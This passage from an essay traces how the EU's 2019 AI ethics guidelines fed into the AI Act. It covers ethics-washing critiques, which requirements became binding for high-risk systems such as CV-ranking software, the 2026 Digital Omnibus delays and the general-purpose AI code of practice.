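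Wagner also criticised the Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why, if the Commission cared about those rights, it did not simply call for them to be implemented. As ethical advice, he argued, they were only "potential fundamental rights", which nobody could enforce. Because the Commission had not said what would trigger stricter rules, he expected it to act only after companies had violated the guidelines often and publicly.

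The answer to his question is that the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and national governments applying EU law, so protecting people from private companies usually takes more specific legislation. His prediction was wrong, because the Commission proposed a law in 2021 even though nobody was counting violations of the guidelines. His tests for serious ethics have held up better. They include early participation by outsiders, independent oversight, and a clear statement of what happens when ethical commitments and law conflict. The expert group held a public consultation, so it did reasonably well on participation, but the guidelines have no independent oversight.

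Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that companies were using ethics as a facade. But she warned against "ethics bashing", or treating moral philosophy as worthless because companies had misused it. She sees ethics as a way to examine competing policies, and it need not favour self-regulation. This seems right, since the case for banning citizen scoring was moral before it was legal. But a good argument cannot make a company stop. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, accepted Bietti's distinction between ethics and its misuse, but thought it unclear how ethics would help prevent that misuse.

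Luciano Floridi, a member of the expert group, gave voluntary ethics a more specific role. As Van Maanen summarises it, Floridi distinguishes "hard ethics", which concerns values, rights and duties and can shape new laws, from "soft ethics", which guides people beyond what existing law requires. Under soft ethics, a software company would first obey discrimination law, then ask what else it owed job applicants. This approach assumes the existing legal framework is legitimate, but in 2019 people disagreed about whether that framework was good enough for AI. It also depends on people following the advice. Van Maanen mentions a controlled study in which ethical guidelines did not change software engineers' behaviour, though he leaves open whether the result applies elsewhere.

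Van Maanen blames the habit of writing lists of principles. He recalls an American commission on medical research in the 1970s whose members usually agreed about particular cases and started to disagree only when they discussed moral principles. The members of the EU's expert group, by contrast, agreed on seven general requirements but not on which uses of AI to rule out.

### From recommendations to a proposal

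The expert group published its *Policy and Investment Recommendations* on 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the guidelines. Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019) counted 33 recommended actions. ALLAI, an organisation co-founded by members of the group, summarised them in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Besides the ban on mass scoring of individuals, its summary lists avoiding disproportionate mass surveillance and restricting autonomous weapons. The group wanted the EU to check which existing laws applied to AI and to make new rules stricter for riskier systems. It also recommended defining "red lines" in dialogue with stakeholders, bringing back a term that industry members had reportedly fought to delete.

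Fanny Hidvegi, who represented the digital rights organisation Access Now in the group, still found the report too vague about red lines and enforcement. Access Now's *More big words on AI, but where are the actions* complained that the overriding aim was to get businesses and governments to use as much AI as possible, as soon as possible, but welcomed the call to ban citizen scoring.

In July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become president of the Commission, promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days. Within that period, on 19 February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document with policy options, instead of a bill. It proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI, which would always include recruitment software, and a voluntary label for other systems.

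The White Paper contains some of the best evidence that the ethics work helped prepare the law. Using feedback on the guidelines, the Commission checked existing legislation against their seven requirements. It concluded that existing law already reflected some of them, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability and human oversight.

Metzinger and Coeckelbergh fairly complained that the Commission had not waited for its own advisers. But this is hard to reconcile with the theory that ethics was a delaying tactic, because a Commission that wanted to stall would have had good reason to wait.

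The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to ITPro's *EU proposes strict regulations to curb AI misuse*, the draft classed AI for recruitment, credit scoring and border control as high-risk and banned social scoring by governments. In its impact assessment, the Commission dated the preparatory work to the creation of the expert group in 2018. In the memorandum attached to the proposal, it said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the guidelines. The Commission had an interest in presenting those years as preparation, though anyone can compare the guidelines with the proposal.

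Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group, criticized the draft in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha et al., 2021). The paper called the list of prohibited practices incomplete, and called for stronger protection against social scoring and biometric identification and a ban on emotion recognition.

The Commission proposed the Act three years after the 2018 strategy, and the Act entered into force slightly more than three years after that, on 1 August 2024. The voluntary phase can explain only the first of these periods, and probably not all of it, because the Commission also needed time for consultation and an impact assessment. Nobody can know whether the Commission would have proposed a law sooner without the guidelines, though in April 2018 it had promised only to review existing laws "if necessary".

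### Which parts became law?

Most regulators had issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, but the EU chose binding rules, as Smuha observed in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. However, it did not make the 2019 guidelines binding. *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act refers to them and describes their seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". A recital explains a law but creates no duties.

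The EU AI Act also refers to the guidelines in its provisions on voluntary codes of conduct. Article 95 requires the Commission and the member states to encourage codes through which makers of lower-risk systems can choose to meet some or all of the high-risk requirements. Its second paragraph names the EU's ethics guidelines as possible material for such codes. In recital 165, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces alongside the article, lawmakers encourage the makers of all AI systems to apply elements of the guidelines voluntarily, so authorities still cannot fine a company just for ignoring them.

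Much of the guidelines' content became compulsory, but only for high-risk systems. These are mainly AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as recruitment.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Status for high-risk systems under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Duty to design the system so that people can supervise it, and to assign competent people to do so |
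| Technical robustness and safety | Duty to manage risks and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Duty to control the quality of training data; privacy remains mainly a matter for the GDPR |
| Transparency | Duty to keep logs and give users instructions; in many cases, duty to tell the people affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly a duty: makers must look for bias in their data and address it, but consulting affected groups is mostly voluntary |
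| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary |
| Accountability | Duty to document the system, manage its quality and allow authorities to examine it |

The red lines had mixed results. Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act now prohibits social scoring, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The final ban is wider than the 2021 proposal because it covers private companies as well as governments. But it applies only if a score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

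Identifying people by their faces is only partly prohibited. Police may not do it live in public places, except for certain purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. On covert AI, lawmakers required that people be told they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it excludes military AI. Metzinger and Bergmann therefore got one prohibition in roughly the form they wanted and part of another.

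The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the AI Act to raise the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The bans also cover systems that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

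### Software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Under the 2019 guidelines, its engineers would ask whether the software might discriminate, for example by favouring people whose careers resemble those of past employees. They would test for this, let a recruiter override the ranking, find a way to explain the ranking to applicants, and provide for redress. The company would judge its own answers and could skip the exercise without penalty.

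Under the AI Act, the software is high-risk because it evaluates candidates for jobs. There is an exemption for systems that perform only minor tasks, but it does not cover profiling, the automated evaluation of people's personal characteristics, which is what this software does. Before selling it, the company must:

- assess the risks and reduce them;
- examine the training data for bias and take steps to correct it;
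- write technical documentation and make the software keep logs;
- give employers instructions and a way to supervise the system;
- test its accuracy and security, and set up a quality management system;
- complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the requirements, and register it in an EU database.

The company must keep monitoring the software after the sale and report serious incidents. The employer's duties include assigning a trained person to oversee the rankings and telling applicants about the system. If the employer rejects an applicant based on the ranking, and the decision significantly affects them, the applicant can ask the employer to explain the part the ranking played.

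In this case, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself. Among the sensitive uses listed in the annex, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessment body, as the European Parliament and Council of the EU confirm in the Omnibus. The company still judges its own work, as it would have done in 2019, but it must now keep evidence that a national authority can later demand. If the same corporate group made both the software and the general-purpose AI model underneath it, the supervisor is usually the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises and copy its records.

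A breach of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000. None of this money goes to the rejected applicant. Applicants can complain to the authority, but they would have to rely on other law, such as discrimination law, to get compensation.

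### The delay to 2027 and 2028

No company making such software has to meet these high-risk requirements yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Under the official text, the requirements for listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products were postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

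The European Parliament and Council of the EU justify the delay mainly by a lack of preparation. The technical standards that would tell companies in detail how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much and put effective application of the rules at risk. This argument is reasonable, because without standards a careful company might have paid for tests that later proved to be wrong, and a duty that no authority was ready to enforce would have been close to voluntary in practice, like the 2019 guidelines.

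The people whom the AI Act protects did not cause the delay, but much of the harm from it falls on them. An applicant rejected in early 2027 can use discrimination and data protection law, but cannot count on the software's maker having tested it for bias under the Act. Companies had also known the original deadline since 2024, and those that prepared on time gained little from doing so.

The delay also lets more systems avoid the requirements permanently. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. If the maker of the ranking software sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those that only private employers use have no such date. Many makers will probably update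 their software enough to lose the exemption, though they will have a reason to avoid big changes.

The Omnibus changed the substance of the law as well as its timing. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

The ethics guidelines had little to do with this postponement. Companies that wanted more time asked for it directly. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, published an open letter calling for a two-year pause. Lawmakers gave them less than that. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so the same argument could recur in 2027 if the standards are late again.

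### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU still uses voluntary rules. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society organisations, much as in 2019. The code covers transparency and copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security.

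A company can refuse to sign, but it must still meet the legal duties that the code helps with, which have applied to new models since August 2025. All makers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law, and makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can use the code to show that they comply, and those that don't follow it must find another way to do so. Meta, which declined to sign in July 2025, still had the same duties as its competitors. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

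Article 56 of the EU AI Act (2024) also allowed the Commission to impose common rules if the drafters did not finish the code in time or the AI Office found it inadequate. This gave companies a reason to negotiate seriously, since a weak code might have led to rules they liked less. The expert group's industry members faced no such threat in 2019, so they could keep a red line out of the guidelines without risking that the Commission would impose rules instead.

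However, the European Parliament and Council of the EU note in the Omnibus that codes like this one have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities need not assume that a company following one obeys the law.
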